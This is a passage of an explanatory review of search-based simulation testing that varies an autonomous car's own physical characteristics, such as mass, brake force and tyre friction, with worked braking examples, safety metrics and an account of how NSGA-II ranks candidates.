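# Searching for the small vehicle changes that make an autonomous driving system unsafe

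## Why the same driving software can be safe in one car and unsafe in another

An autonomous driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a car without a human driver. Developers test these systems largely in simulation, where they vary the traffic, road and weather around one unchanging car. A small body of research instead repeats a single driving situation and varies the car, for instance its mass, tyre grip or brake strength. A search algorithm looks for the smallest change to the car that turns a safe run into an unsafe one. This matters because cars change physically over their lives, and because a manufacturer may install the same software in several models.

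### From sensor data to a moving car

The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for levels 3 to 5, which include driverless taxis. An advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) takes over only part of the driving, such as emergency braking, distance keeping or lane centring, and the literature mostly uses the term for levels 0 to 2.

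A typical ADS works in a repeating cycle. Perception turns data from cameras, radar, laser scanners and a map into an estimate of where the car is, what surrounds it and where other road users are heading. Planning produces a short trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Control converts that trajectory into steering, accelerator and brake commands. Some systems replace most of this chain with one neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, and many assistance systems lack some of these stages.

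The car's physical behaviour matters after the last of these steps, because how much a brake command slows the car depends on hardware such as the brakes and tyres. The sensors then measure the new position and speed, and the cycle starts again. This feedback compensates for much of the variation in how cars respond. If a heavily loaded car slows too little, for example, the controller can command more braking a fraction of a second later. Feedback stops helping once the brakes are fully applied or the delay has used up the available distance.

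### What the software takes for granted about the car

Any planner needs some estimate of what the car can do, whether it is written in a settings file or only implicit in a neural network's training examples. To build tests, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) describes a car's abilities with three functions: the distance it needs to brake from speed $v$ to a standstill, the time it needs to cover a distance $x$ while accelerating from $v$, and the speed it has reached at the end of that distance. A driver pulling out at a junction makes the same estimates by feel, because the car must be able either to stop before the crossing or to clear it before the next vehicle arrives.

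For braking, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of safety measures, gives the minimum stopping distance as

$$d_{stop} = \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the strongest deceleration available. A car that has lost a quarter of its braking ability therefore needs a third more road. For steering, the simplest model in the same review has the car's heading change at the rate $\frac{v}{L}\tan\phi$, with steering angle $\phi$ and wheelbase $L$, the distance between the axles. At a steering angle of 5 degrees, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase follows a circle of about 31 metres' radius; with a 3-metre wheelbase the radius is about 34 metres. A controller tuned on the shorter car would send the longer one wide at first and then have to correct. Size matters more simply. If the software's stored width is too small, the car passes closer to everything than planned.

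Errors of this kind occur even on an unmodified car. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware and the autopilots of two simulators, varying the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. They traced the accidents mainly to the systems overestimating the vehicle's capabilities as it went from approaching a danger zone to crossing it, and also found unrealistic assumptions about acceleration and deceleration. A wrong assumption does not always cause an accident, though. If the car needs 5 metres more to stop than the software expects, the error has no visible effect when there are 50 metres to spare, but it causes a crash when there are fewer than 5.

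### What changes a car

*Safety Assessment of Vehicle Characteristics Variations in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) names wear and tear and production errors as frequent causes of these variations. Loading, replacement parts and a switch to another vehicle model also cause them.

| Vehicle characteristic | What it affects | What changes it in real life |
|---|---|---|
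| Mass | Braking, acceleration, load on the tyres | Passengers, luggage, a heavier battery or equipment version |
| Centre of gravity and yaw inertia (resistance to turning about the vertical axis) | How quickly the car turns in, how weight shifts between the axles | Position of the load, a roof box, another model |
| Tyre friction | The upper limit on both braking and cornering | Tread wear, pressure, ageing, a different tyre |
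| Maximum brake force | Stopping distance | Worn pads or discs, heat, replacement pads, production tolerance |
| Steering range and response | Tightness of turns, delay in lane changes | Worn joints, misalignment, production tolerance, another model |
| Wheel radius | Force at the road for a given torque, speed computed from wheel rotation | Tread wear, pressure, another tyre size |
| Wheelbase, length and width | Turning radius, clearance | Another model |
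| Engine or motor torque and gearing | Time needed to clear a junction or merge | Wear, battery condition, another engine version |
| Air drag | Slowing at high speed | A roof box, another body shape |

Some of these shifts are large in ordinary use. The simulated saloon in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) has a mass of 1,669 kg, so four passengers of 75 kg each would add 18%. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) models the joint effect of tyre wear and pressure by multiplying the road's friction by a random factor between 0.8 and 1, which is a modelling choice rather than a measurement. The choice of tyre can matter about as much. In the data used by *Vehicle Dynamics Control for Simultaneous Optimization of Tire Emissions and Performance* (2025), a hard, slow-wearing tyre has about 17% less maximum traction than a soft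 one.

Friction is an awkward case because it depends on both the tyre and the road. The tyre study represents a wet road by halving the peak tyre force, and a tester could use the same reduction in the simulator to represent a worn tyre. The two cases differ when other vehicles are involved, because rain lengthens every vehicle's stopping distance, whereas worn tyres lengthen only one car's, and the car in front can still brake as hard as before.

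### One scenario, many cars

The ego vehicle is the car that the system under test drives. A fixed scenario is a driving situation whose road, weather, other road users, start and goal stay the same in every run. A vehicle characteristic is one physical property of the ego vehicle, and a vehicle setting gives a value for every characteristic under study. Pan and colleagues, whose search method is SafeVar, call this a vehicle characteristics setting (VCS). The original setting is the one with which the system normally runs and is tested. A critical setting is a changed setting that makes the fixed scenario unsafe. Whether a setting is critical depends on the scenario as well as on the car and the software. For example, the same brakes may cause a crash behind a lorry that stops suddenly but be adequate on an empty road.

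Trying hundreds of vehicle settings on real cars would be slow and dangerous. In a simulator, the car is a set of equations with parameters that a tester can change. At each time step, the simulator takes the driving software's commands, computes the forces and the resulting motion, and returns new sensor data. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) lists mass, gear ratio, drag, tyre friction and wheel stiffness among the parameters of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. Changing them takes a few lines of code. The example in CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* sets a car's mass to 10,000 kg in one line. CARLA's wheel class includes default values for tyre friction (2.0), maximum brake torque (1,500) and maximum steering angle (70 degrees), and a tester can overwrite each one separately.

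How a simulator links its parameters matters as much as their values. In *Digital Twins in the Cloud* (2025), the brake torque follows from the car's mass and a calibrated braking distance:

$$\tau_{brake} = \frac{M v^2}{2 D_{brake}} R_b,$$

with $M$ the mass that the wheel carries, $D_{brake}$ the braking distance and $R_b$ the radius of the brake disc. Taken literally, a tester who raises $M$ here also raises the braking torque in proportion, so the extra load would hardly lengthen the stop. On a real car the brakes do not grow with the luggage. (How closely simulated cars match real ones is a large question of its own.)

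### Measuring how unsafe a run was

The simplest safety measure is 1 if the run contains a collision and 0 otherwise. A near miss and a comfortable pass both score 0, so the measure is a poor guide for a search that relies on detecting whether it is getting closer to danger.

Minimum distance fills that gap. If $d(t)$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest other object at time $t$, the measure for the whole run is

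$$d_{min} = \min_t d(t),$$

and zero means contact. A tester can also set a limit above zero. For an automated parking system, *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) took over an industrial partner's requirement that the moving car stay at least 0.8 metres from other objects. The way of measuring needs some care when the car itself varies. Zhong and colleagues report that studies take the distance either between the centres of two objects or between their nearest surfaces, and the centre-to-centre version would miss an ego vehicle that had become longer.

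Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if both carried on as they are. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits it to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used measure of its kind. For one car following another, the formula in *From Words to Collisions* (2025) amounts to the free gap divided by the closing speed:

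$$TTC = \frac{x_{lead} - x_{ego} - \ell}{v_{ego} - v_{lead}},$$

where $x$ is position, $\ell$ is the vehicle length to subtract and the ego vehicle is the faster of the two. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* warns that TTC loses much of its validity at intersections, where paths cross instead of running one behind the other.

TTC at any single moment does not reflect what the car can do. If a car travels at 20 m/s and is 40 metres from a standing lorry, TTC is 2 seconds whatever the state of the brakes. To stop in time, the car needs a deceleration of $v^2/(2d)$, or 5 m/s². A car capable of 8 m/s² can stop in time, but one that can manage only 4.5 m/s² will hit the lorry. The review's brake threat number divides the required deceleration by the available one, which gives 0.63 for the first car and 1.11 for the second. A value of 1 or more means that braking alone cannot prevent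 the collision. Over a complete run, weak brakes also affect minimum distance and minimum TTC, since both keep falling until contact.

Once a collision has happened, the remaining question is how bad it was. A simulator can simply record the impact speed. It is also possible to predict it, as the review does for a car approaching a crossing:

$$v_{impact} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2b\,(d - v\,t_r)},$$

with $d$ the distance to the crossing, $t_r$ the reaction time and $b$ again the available deceleration. (A negative number under the root means that the car stops short.) Mass enters when two vehicles collide. The speed change that vehicle 1 undergoes is $\Delta v = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}(v_2 - v_1)$, so added load softens the blow for the ego vehicle and hardens it for the other. According to an approximation by Joksch that the review reproduces, the probability of a fatality is about $(\Delta v / 31.74)^4$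 with $\Delta v$ in m/s. That is 1% at 10 m/s and 16% at 20 m/s, which is why some studies treat a fast collision as a worse result than a slow one.

### Why most tests leave the car alone

The 32 works that Zhong and colleagues reviewed mostly vary how other road users move. Their list of searched parameters includes the ego vehicle's starting position, speed and acceleration and its target position and speed, but not its mass, tyres or brakes. A more recent review, *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), examined 17 studies together with 21 practitioners from a car company. The methods in those studies likewise manipulate traffic, scenery, pedestrians, lane markings and camera images rather than the ego vehicle's physical properties. The review selected studies on systems built as one neural network, so it covers only part of the field. Some test generators alter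 the vehicles around the ego vehicle. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) swaps the model of nearby cars, and *Txt2Sce* (2025) changes the acceleration, braking and speed limits in its descriptions of moving road users.

Two decent reasons for this are that most of the unpredictability comes from traffic and that simulation is slow. *Misconfiguration Software Testing for Failure Emergence in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2024) notes that simulating a 30-second scenario realistically takes about 30 seconds. Ten vehicle characteristics with three values each make 59,049 combinations, so testing them all would take roughly 20 days of computing for a single scenario.

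*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) covers only nominal operation, in which the vehicle has no defects and faithfully executes the commands it receives. It leaves flat tyres and brake failures to specialised techniques such as fault injection, the deliberate insertion of failures. This division seems sensible, but much ordinary driving fits neither category. For example, a car with five people aboard, half-worn tyres and replacement brake pads is not defective, yet it differs from the car that was tested.

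The same paper argues that a test no driver could pass provides no information about the software. It cites a manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that steers the surrounding traffic into conflicts, which found the other vehicles at fault in 151. The objection applies equally to experiments on the car, since anyone can cause a crash by reducing the brake force to almost nothing. This is a large part of why the size of the change matters. A crash after a 5% loss of braking suggests that the system was driving with hardly any margin, whereas physics alone explains a crash after a 90% loss.

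### Three meanings of "configuration"

The word "configuration" means different things in different papers on this topic. *Analyzing the Impact of Product Configuration Variations on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Yin, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) uses it in its title for the physical make-up of the car, which corresponds to the vehicle setting. Chen and colleagues use it for the options of the driving software, and Apollo and Autoware each have about 2,000 or more of these. In the "critical configurations" of Li and colleagues (2024), it means the vehicles' positions, speeds and routes at the start of a test.

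The physical and software meanings overlap in practice because engineers adjust software options to suit a particular vehicle. Chen and colleagues point out that some bugs may stay hidden until someone makes such an adjustment. A car can therefore become unsafe because its hardware has changed and no longer matches the values in the software, or because someone has entered the wrong values for sound hardware.

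## A worked example: one emergency stop and three vehicle characteristics

The example in this section uses invented numbers. It is simple enough to solve on a pocket calculator, so readers can work out what a search should find before running one.

A car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead. The driving software commands full braking, and the brakes take hold after 0.2 seconds. The car covers 3 metres in that time, which leaves 17 metres for the stop. All of this belongs to the fixed scenario. The vehicle setting has three values: the mass $m$, the maximum brake force $F$ and the tyre friction $\mu$. They determine the deceleration

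$$a = \min\left(9.81\,\mu,\ \frac{F}{m}\right)$$

and, with it, the gap that remains when the car has stopped:

$$g = \max\left(0,\ 17 - \frac{15^2}{2a}\right).$$

The deceleration is the smaller of two terms. The first is the limit set by the tyres' grip, which does not depend on mass because a heavier car also presses harder on its tyres. The second is the most the brakes can deliver.

In the original setting, the car has a mass of 1,500 kg, a brake force of 12,000 N and a friction coefficient of 0.9. The tyres would allow a deceleration of 8.83 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 8 m/s², so the car needs 14.06 metres and stops with 2.94 metres to spare. It hits the obstacle if the deceleration falls below $225/(2 \times 17)$, or 6.62 m/s². If only one characteristic changes, the car reaches this limit when mass rises by about 21%, brake force falls by about 17% or friction falls by about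 25%. If mass and brake force change together, a 9.5% rise in mass and a 9.5% fall in brake force are enough.

Unlike the other two characteristics, friction has no effect until it falls below about 0.815, a loss of 9.4%, because above that level brake force limits the deceleration. A tester who lowered friction by 5% and saw an identical run might wrongly conclude that grip is irrelevant to this stop. The threshold also depends on the car's other characteristics. With 10% more brake force, friction would start to matter at 0.897, so almost any loss of grip would lengthen the stop.

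### Which change is the smallest?

We can combine the three changes into one number in several ways. Let $r_i$ be the relative change in characteristic $i$, so that 10% more mass gives 0.1. The simplest measure is the sum of the absolute values, $\sum |r_i|$. The Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum r_i^2}$, is the straight-line distance from the original setting. A third measure uses only the largest single change. Each row below describes a car at the boundary between crashing and not crashing.

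| Change | Sum | Euclidean distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction −25.0% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Mass +20.9% | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| Brake force −17.3% | **0.173** | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Mass +9.5%, brake force −9.5% | 0.189 | 0.134 | **0.095** |
| Mass +8.5%, brake force −10.3% | 0.187 | **0.133** | 0.103 |

Each of the three measures gives a different smallest dangerous change. By the sum, it is weaker brakes alone. By Euclidean distance, it is a mix of mass and brake changes, because squaring makes two moderate changes count for less than one large one. None of these answers is more correct than the others, but which one a study reports as "the smallest change" depends on its choice of formula.

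The scale matters at least as much. Relative change treats 10% more mass and 10% less brake force as equally big steps, although loading luggage can add that much mass in five minutes. With four passengers, this car weighs 1,800 kg and stops 12.5 centimetres short of the obstacle. If it also loses 1% of its brake force, it crashes. Suppose a tester considers variations of 20% in mass and 5% in brake force normal, and divides each change by its normal variation before computing the Euclidean distance. The nearest crash is then a car with 19% more mass and only 1.4% less brake force. This answer seems more useful to me, but it depends on knowing how much real cars vary.

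### How NSGA-II searches

A complete driving system gives us no formula to solve, so we have to run a simulator for one vehicle setting at a time. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026), which presents a testing tool for the CARLA simulator, describes the usual loop: alter some candidates, simulate them, check each run for a failure, compute a score to guide the search, and select promising candidates for the next round. Its candidates are traffic scenarios, but the loop is the same for vehicle settings.

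NSGA-II (nondominated sorting genetic algorithm II) is often used for the selecting and altering. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, designed it for problems with several objectives and no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Pan and colleagues use it in SafeVar. In the braking example, the search minimizes two objectives, the Euclidean size of the change and the remaining gap.

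Each candidate is a list of three numbers, such as 1,650 kg, 10,800 N and 0.9. The tester sets a lower and an upper bound for each number, which keeps the search away from cars with almost no braking force. The algorithm draws a first population at random within the bounds and simulates every member. To choose a parent, it draws two candidates and takes the better one.

Crossover then combines two parents. For numerical values, Deb and colleagues use simulated binary crossover, which places the two children's values symmetrically around the parents' average:

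$$c_{1,2} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} \pm \beta\,\frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a random factor, usually near 1, so the children's values tend to lie near the parents'. Suppose one parent has 10% less brake force and the other has 10% more mass. With $\beta = 0.8$, the children's masses are 1,515 and 1,635 kg and their brake forces are 10,920 and 11,880 N. Implementations usually decide at random which child receives which value, so one child may get both the higher mass (1,635 kg) and the lower brake force (10,920 N). That child stops with 0.16 metres to spare, compared with 1.38 and 1.53 metres for its parents.

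Mutation shifts a value by a random amount, usually a small one. Suppose it lowers that child's friction from 0.9 to 0.87. The gap stays at 0.16 metres because the brakes still set the limit, but the size of the change grows from 0.127 to 0.132. If the population also contains the same car with its friction intact, the mutated car is strictly worse and ranks lower. The algorithm therefore gradually removes changes that have no effect on the gap.

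### Ranking five settings by hand

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Five settings are enough to see how the ranking works.

| Setting | Size of change | Remaining gap | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.94 m | none | 1 |
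| Brake force −10% | 0.100 | 1.38 m | none | 1 |
| Mass +10% | 0.100 | 1.53 m | brake force −10% | 2 |
| Both of these changes | 0.141 | 0 (crash) | none | 1 |
| Friction −15% | 0.150 | 2.01 m | brake force −10%, mass +10%, both | 3 |

The car with weaker brakes dominates the heavier car because their changes are equally large and the heavier car leaves a wider gap. The car with less friction is worse still, with the largest change and a gap of two metres. For each candidate, NSGA-II counts how many others dominate it. Those with a count of zero (the original, the weaker brakes and the combination) form the first front. The algorithm then sets them aside and lowers the counts of the candidates they dominated. The heavier car's count drops from one to zero, which puts it in the second front. The count for the car with less friction drops only from three to one, so that car goes in the third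 front.

Rank alone cannot decide which candidates to keep when the first front contains more of them than there are places, so the algorithm also computes a crowding distance. For each objective, it divides the difference between a candidate's two neighbours on the same front by the full range, then adds the results. The candidates at the two ends receive an infinite value so that they are always kept. If we add a car with 5% less brake force, which has a size of 0.05 and a gap of 2.20 metres, it also belongs to the first front. Its crowding distance is $0.71 + 0.53 = 1.24$, while that of the car with 10% less brake force is $0.65 + 0.75 = 1.39$. If there is room for only three of the four candidates, the algorithm drops the 5% car because its smaller crowding distance means that it is in a more crowded part of the front.

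In each generation, the algorithm combines parents and children into one pool, twice the size of the normal population, and fills the next population from it front by front. If the last front does not fit, the algorithm uses crowding distance to choose which of its members to keep. Because parents and children are ranked together, good parents are not discarded just because a generation has passed.

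A Pareto front can include safe settings. The unchanged car is always on the first front, since no change can be smaller than zero, and two of the three first-front settings in the table are safe. *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues, 2023), a framework for this kind of testing, handles this by filtering the final candidates with a separate failure criterion.

### How far to trust the algorithm

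Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with two other algorithms on nine mathematical test problems. NSGA-II had the best spread of candidates along the front on all nine and came closest to the true front on seven. Each run could use 25,000 evaluations, which take almost no time when each one only computes a formula. At 30 seconds per simulated drive, they would take nearly nine days. More computers help, since Cheng and colleagues found that throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of simulator instances running in parallel. But driving studies still have to use far fewer evaluations.

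In one of the harder test problems, many false fronts surround the true one, and NSGA-II got stuck on one of them until Deb and colleagues changed a parameter so that mutation took larger steps. Friction causes a similar problem in the braking example. Starting from the original car, any friction loss below 9.4% increases the size of the change without affecting the gap, so the original dominates all those candidates. A search that took only small steps would therefore never find that friction can cause a crash.

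In the other problem, progress requires changing all variables together in a fixed relation, but the crossover operator handles each variable separately. NSGA-II got nearer to the front than the other two algorithms but found only some solutions close to it. Mass and brake force are linked in a similar but milder way. If a car on the edge of crashing regains some brake force, it stays on that edge only if its mass rises by a matching amount.

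*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the present question, though it tests image, text and code models instead of cars. It uses NSGA-II to find input corruptions, such as noise plus blur, that lower a model's performance a lot while leaving the input close to the original. Four kinds of corruption at six levels each make 1,296 combinations. The study evaluated all of them, which is rarely possible with a driving simulator, so the true front was known. NSGA-II recovered it up to 2.15 times faster than the other search methods.

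This advantage is real but smaller than it may sound, because the search still had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of all combinations to recover the front. Arif and colleagues also chose the algorithm's parameters with 5,120 trial runs on the same four benchmarks, which would be impractical with a slow simulator. However, recovering the entire front is demanding, and a tester who wants one small dangerous change needs to find much less.

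### Measuring danger on both sides of a crash

The remaining gap works well as an objective for cars that stop, but it is zero for every car that crashes, whether the car touches the obstacle at walking pace or hits it hard. Impact speed has the opposite problem, because it is zero for every car that stops. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019) warn in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* that the optimiser performs like random selection where the score is constant.

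For safety distances, they propose measuring the remaining buffer, which is the actual distance minus the safe distance at each moment. The lowest value in a run is its score, and a negative value means the car came too close. In the braking example, let the safe distance at speed $v$ be the distance the original car would need to stop, $v^2/16$. If a weakened car still stops in time, its lowest buffer is the remaining gap. If it crashes, its lowest buffer is $-v_{impact}^2/16$. Faster crashes therefore get lower values, and the same scale ranks both safe stops and crashes.

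Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, also wanted guidance on both sides, but towards a different target. They were looking for crashes that a car only just fails to avoid and near misses that almost became crashes. Their cost is

$$(1 + s)\,(v_{coll}^2 + TTC_{min}^2),$$

where $s$ is the share of the car's side that the collision involves. After a crash, $TTC_{min}$ is zero and $v_{coll}$ is the actual impact speed. Without a crash, $v_{coll}$ is the speed at which the vehicles would have met had they carried on unchanged from the moment of smallest time to collision. The table applies all four measures to the braking example, leaving out the factor $(1+s)$ because it is the same in every run.

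| Setting | Remaining gap (m) | Impact speed (m/s) | Buffer (m) | Tuncali and Fainekos's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 47.7 |
| Brake force −10% | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 | 20.2 |
| Mass +10%, brake force −10% | 0 | 1.57 | −0.15 | 2.5 |
| Brake force −30% | 0 | 5.88 | −2.16 | 34.6 |
| Brake force −50% | 0 | 9.43 | −5.56 | 89.0 |

The buffer keeps falling as the car gets worse, but the cost falls towards the crash boundary and rises again beyond it. Minimising the cost therefore leads to cars that only just crash or only just stop. The cost does not show which of those cars is most like the original, so the search still needs the size of the change as a second objective.

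Another solution is to use distance and speed as two separate objectives. To test an emergency braking system with a crossing pedestrian, Sorokin and colleagues minimise the smallest distance between car and pedestrian and maximise the car's speed at that moment. A run counts as a failure if the distance is zero and the speed is above zero. According to *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), such a pair of objectives produces either near-collisions or collisions at high speed. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) instead minimises the other vehicle's speed along with the distance, on the grounds that a good system should avoid slow collisions.

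These choices reflect different ideas of which failures are interesting. When the car varies, minimizing the size of the change keeps a search for fast crashes from simply weakening the brakes as far as it can. Similarly, favoring low speed keeps the traffic search away from unavoidable collisions. A Pareto front for size of change and impact speed would range from small changes with low-speed crashes to large changes with high-speed ones.

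Averages need more caution. *SafePlanner* (2026) scores a run partly by the average distance between the ego vehicle and another vehicle. In an emergency stop, each moment of the approach would then count as much as each moment of the last half second. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) mostly avoids this problem by adding a separate term for the most dangerous conflict to its average over all conflicts, so a single dangerous conflict still has a noticeable effect on the score.

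### One score or several

Srinivas and Deb (1994), who introduced the first version of NSGA, objected to merging objectives into a single number because the solution then depends largely on the weights. If the search in the braking example minimises $g + w \cdot \text{size}$, the result changes abruptly when $w$ is about 22 metres (22 centimetres of gap per 1% of change). Below that, the nearest crash scores best, which is the desired answer. Above that, the unchanged car scores best and the search reports no crash. The critical weight equals the original gap divided by the size of the nearest crash, so to set the weight safely, a tester would already need to know roughly how large that change is.

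No weight selects the car with 10% less brake force, even though it is on the Pareto front, because any weight that gives it a better score than the original car gives the crashing car an even better one. Missing this car matters to someone who wants to see how the margin shrinks before a crash, though not to someone who only wants to find the nearest crash.

Merging is easier to defend when the objectives do not pull against each other. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), which tested the driving system Apollo, gives that reason for minimising

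$$E = \text{distance to others} - \text{journey length} - 1000 \times \text{accidents}.$$

Even so, terms with larger values count for more. The first term adds up the distance to every other road user at every time step. With ten road users at an average of 50 metres over 100 steps, it comes to 50,000, so a bonus of 1,000 for an accident would make little difference.

Hauer and colleagues combine the goals into a single score that needs no exchange rate. They add an offset to the score of every candidate that has not yet met the first goal, so that it always ranks behind those that have. In the braking example, where lower scores are better, a car that stops could score 10 plus its remaining gap, and a car that crashes could score only the size of its change. The search would first look for any crash and then for crashes that need a smaller change. If the size is limited to less than 10,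 the crash with the smallest change always has the best score. This looks like the better design for anyone who wants just one answer, though it does not find the rest of the front.

Some testers will also care how many characteristics have changed, because engineers can understand a crash due to weak brakes more easily than one due to small shifts in ten properties at once. On Euclidean size and gap alone, the mix of mass and brakes at 0.133 dominates the car with 17.3% less brake force, but both stay on the front if the number of changed characteristics is a third objective. However, candidates dominate one another less often as objectives are added, so the ranking separates them less sharply. Mutation also seldom returns a value exactly to its original, so the algorithm needs either a tolerance below which a change does not count or an operator that resets values. A small overall change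 can still involve many characteristics. The true fronts of Arif and colleagues contained anything from one to all four kinds of corruption.

### The nearest failure and the share of failures

The smallest change that causes a crash measures how far one particular car can drift before it is in danger, if the drift takes the worst possible direction. To estimate how likely a random drift is to be dangerous, a tester would instead draw settings at random from a range and count the crashes.

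In the braking example, we can compute exactly what share of settings lead to a crash. If all three characteristics vary independently and evenly within ±10%, the share is 0.15%. Within ±20%, it is 14%, even though the nearest crash is the same in both cases. The share therefore means little without the range, which should ideally reflect how cars vary in use.

The two quantities also need different experiments. If the true share is 0.15%, a thousand random runs have a 23% chance of containing no crash, and a search would be much better at showing that crashes exist. But the share of crashes among a search's candidates doesn't estimate the share among cars, because the search is designed to concentrate on dangerous settings. The same distinction matters when comparing a search with random search. In the ±20% range, 500 random draws yield about 70 crashes, but on average only one of them comes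 from a change with a Euclidean size below 0.15. A search in that range should therefore be judged by how many small changes leading to a crash it finds, rather than by its total number of crashes.

In *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars*, Cai Huang and Kurniawati (2021) try to connect the distance to failure with a probability. The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) produces the familiar crash-test ratings, and they want a comparable figure that a developer can recompute after every software update. They vary a pedestrian's path and keep the car the same. A planning algorithm starts from a path on which the pedestrian crosses safely and generates paths that end in a collision while staying as close as possible to the safe one. The distance between two paths is the Fréchet distance. If two people walk the paths, varying their pace but never turning back, this is the smallest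 they can keep the largest gap between them. The indicator, called the Safe–Kamikaze Distance, is the average of this distance over many pairs of safe and collision paths.

Let $D$ be the distance for a randomly drawn pair and $\delta$ its average. For a small distance $\eta$, Cai Huang and Kurniawati prove that

$$P(D \le \eta) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D) + 2\eta\delta}{\mathrm{Var}(D) + \delta^2}.$$

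They read this as a ceiling on the probability that a small deformation turns a safe path into a collision, but strictly it limits how often the generated colliding path lies within $\eta$ of the safe one. The planner picks the colliding path because it is close to the safe one, so the bound does not give the share of all nearby paths that end in a collision. The indicator is better understood as an average distance to the nearest failure over several starting points.

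The variance matters more than the proposal implies. If every safe path is exactly 2 units from a collision, the bound for $\eta = 0.1$ is 10%. If half the paths are 0.1 away and the other half 3.9, the average is still 2, but the bound is 53% and the true figure is 50%. Cai Huang and Kurniawati report only the average, partly because they expect the variance to shrink as the number of pairs grows. More pairs make the average more precise, but they don't make the distances less spread out.

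Their experiments still support the basic idea. They tested a simple controller that starts braking when the pedestrian is within a chosen multiple of the stopping distance. For each of nine multiples from 0.5 to 1.15, they compared 500 pairs of paths and measured collision rates separately. As the controller became more cautious, the indicator rose and the collision rate fell. A machine-learning controller in CARLA had no collisions on either of two sets of safe paths, but its indicator was 2.31 for artificially generated paths and 5.70 for paths recorded from real pedestrians. Such a large gap for one controller suggests that the indicator can rank different cars only if they all face the same paths.

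The same caution applies when the car varies and the scenario stays fixed. In the braking example, with the same car and software, the smallest vehicle change that causes a crash has a Euclidean size of 0.133 when the obstacle is 20 metres away, 0.046 at 18 metres and 0.304 at 25 metres.

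## The first searches over vehicle and product parameters, 2014 to 2021

Research on searching over a car's own parameters began with the controller of a single engine part, which Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues studied with the supplier Delphi in *MiL Testing of Highly Configurable Continuous Controllers* (2014). Later studies covered a pedestrian warning system, whole families of car products and then driver assistance in general.

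### An air flap with six tuning values

The part is a flap in a supercharger, a compressor that raises the pressure of the air going to the engine. The flap's position runs from 0 (open, lowest pressure) to 1 (closed, highest pressure). The controller compares the desired position with the actual one and moves the flap to remove the difference $e(t)$. In its basic form, such a controller computes

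$$\text{output} = K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int e(t)\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the coefficients to suit the hardware and then keep them fixed. Delphi's controller has six such tuning values. The controller and the simulated flap have 443 blocks in total in Simulink, a program for modelling control systems.

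Most companies test a controller model on a few inputs that engineers pick from experience, usually with just one set of tuning values. The same research group had already automated the choice of inputs with a search over two numbers, the flap's starting position and its target position. The 2014 study added the six tuning values, each within its own range (3.5 to 4 for the first, for example, and 0 to 0.13 for the third). It ran a separate search for the worst case of each of three requirements:

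- Stability: the largest remaining difference between the desired and actual positions once the flap should have settled.
- Smoothness: the furthest the flap overshoots or undershoots its target.
- Responsiveness: the time the flap takes to get close to its target.

| Worst case found | Manual tests | Search with one set of tuning values | Search with varied tuning values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation after settling | none | none | 2.2% |
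| Overshoot or undershoot | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Response time | 50 ms | 80 ms | 170 ms |

The first row matters most because neither the manual tests nor the earlier search had found any stability problem. The extra overshoot also matters because it can make the flap hit other parts and damage them over time.

The last column is weak evidence of the algorithm's quality, though, because if the ranges include the original tuning, varying more values can only leave the true worst case the same or make it worse. The column does show that tuning matters a great deal for this controller, as the slowest response took more than twice as long.

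The study differs from a search for small vehicle changes in two ways. It looked for the worst case anywhere in the ranges, however far from the usual values. It also changed the controller's tuning, and the paper describes no matching change to the simulated flap. Some of the bad cases may therefore combine a flap with tuning values that no engineer would choose for it, which is closer to entering the wrong settings for sound hardware than to driving a worn car.

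### Replacing simulations with predictions

Each simulation covered two seconds of the flap's operation but took about 31 seconds to compute, so a 3,000-second search could run fewer than 100 simulations. That is very few for eight variables.

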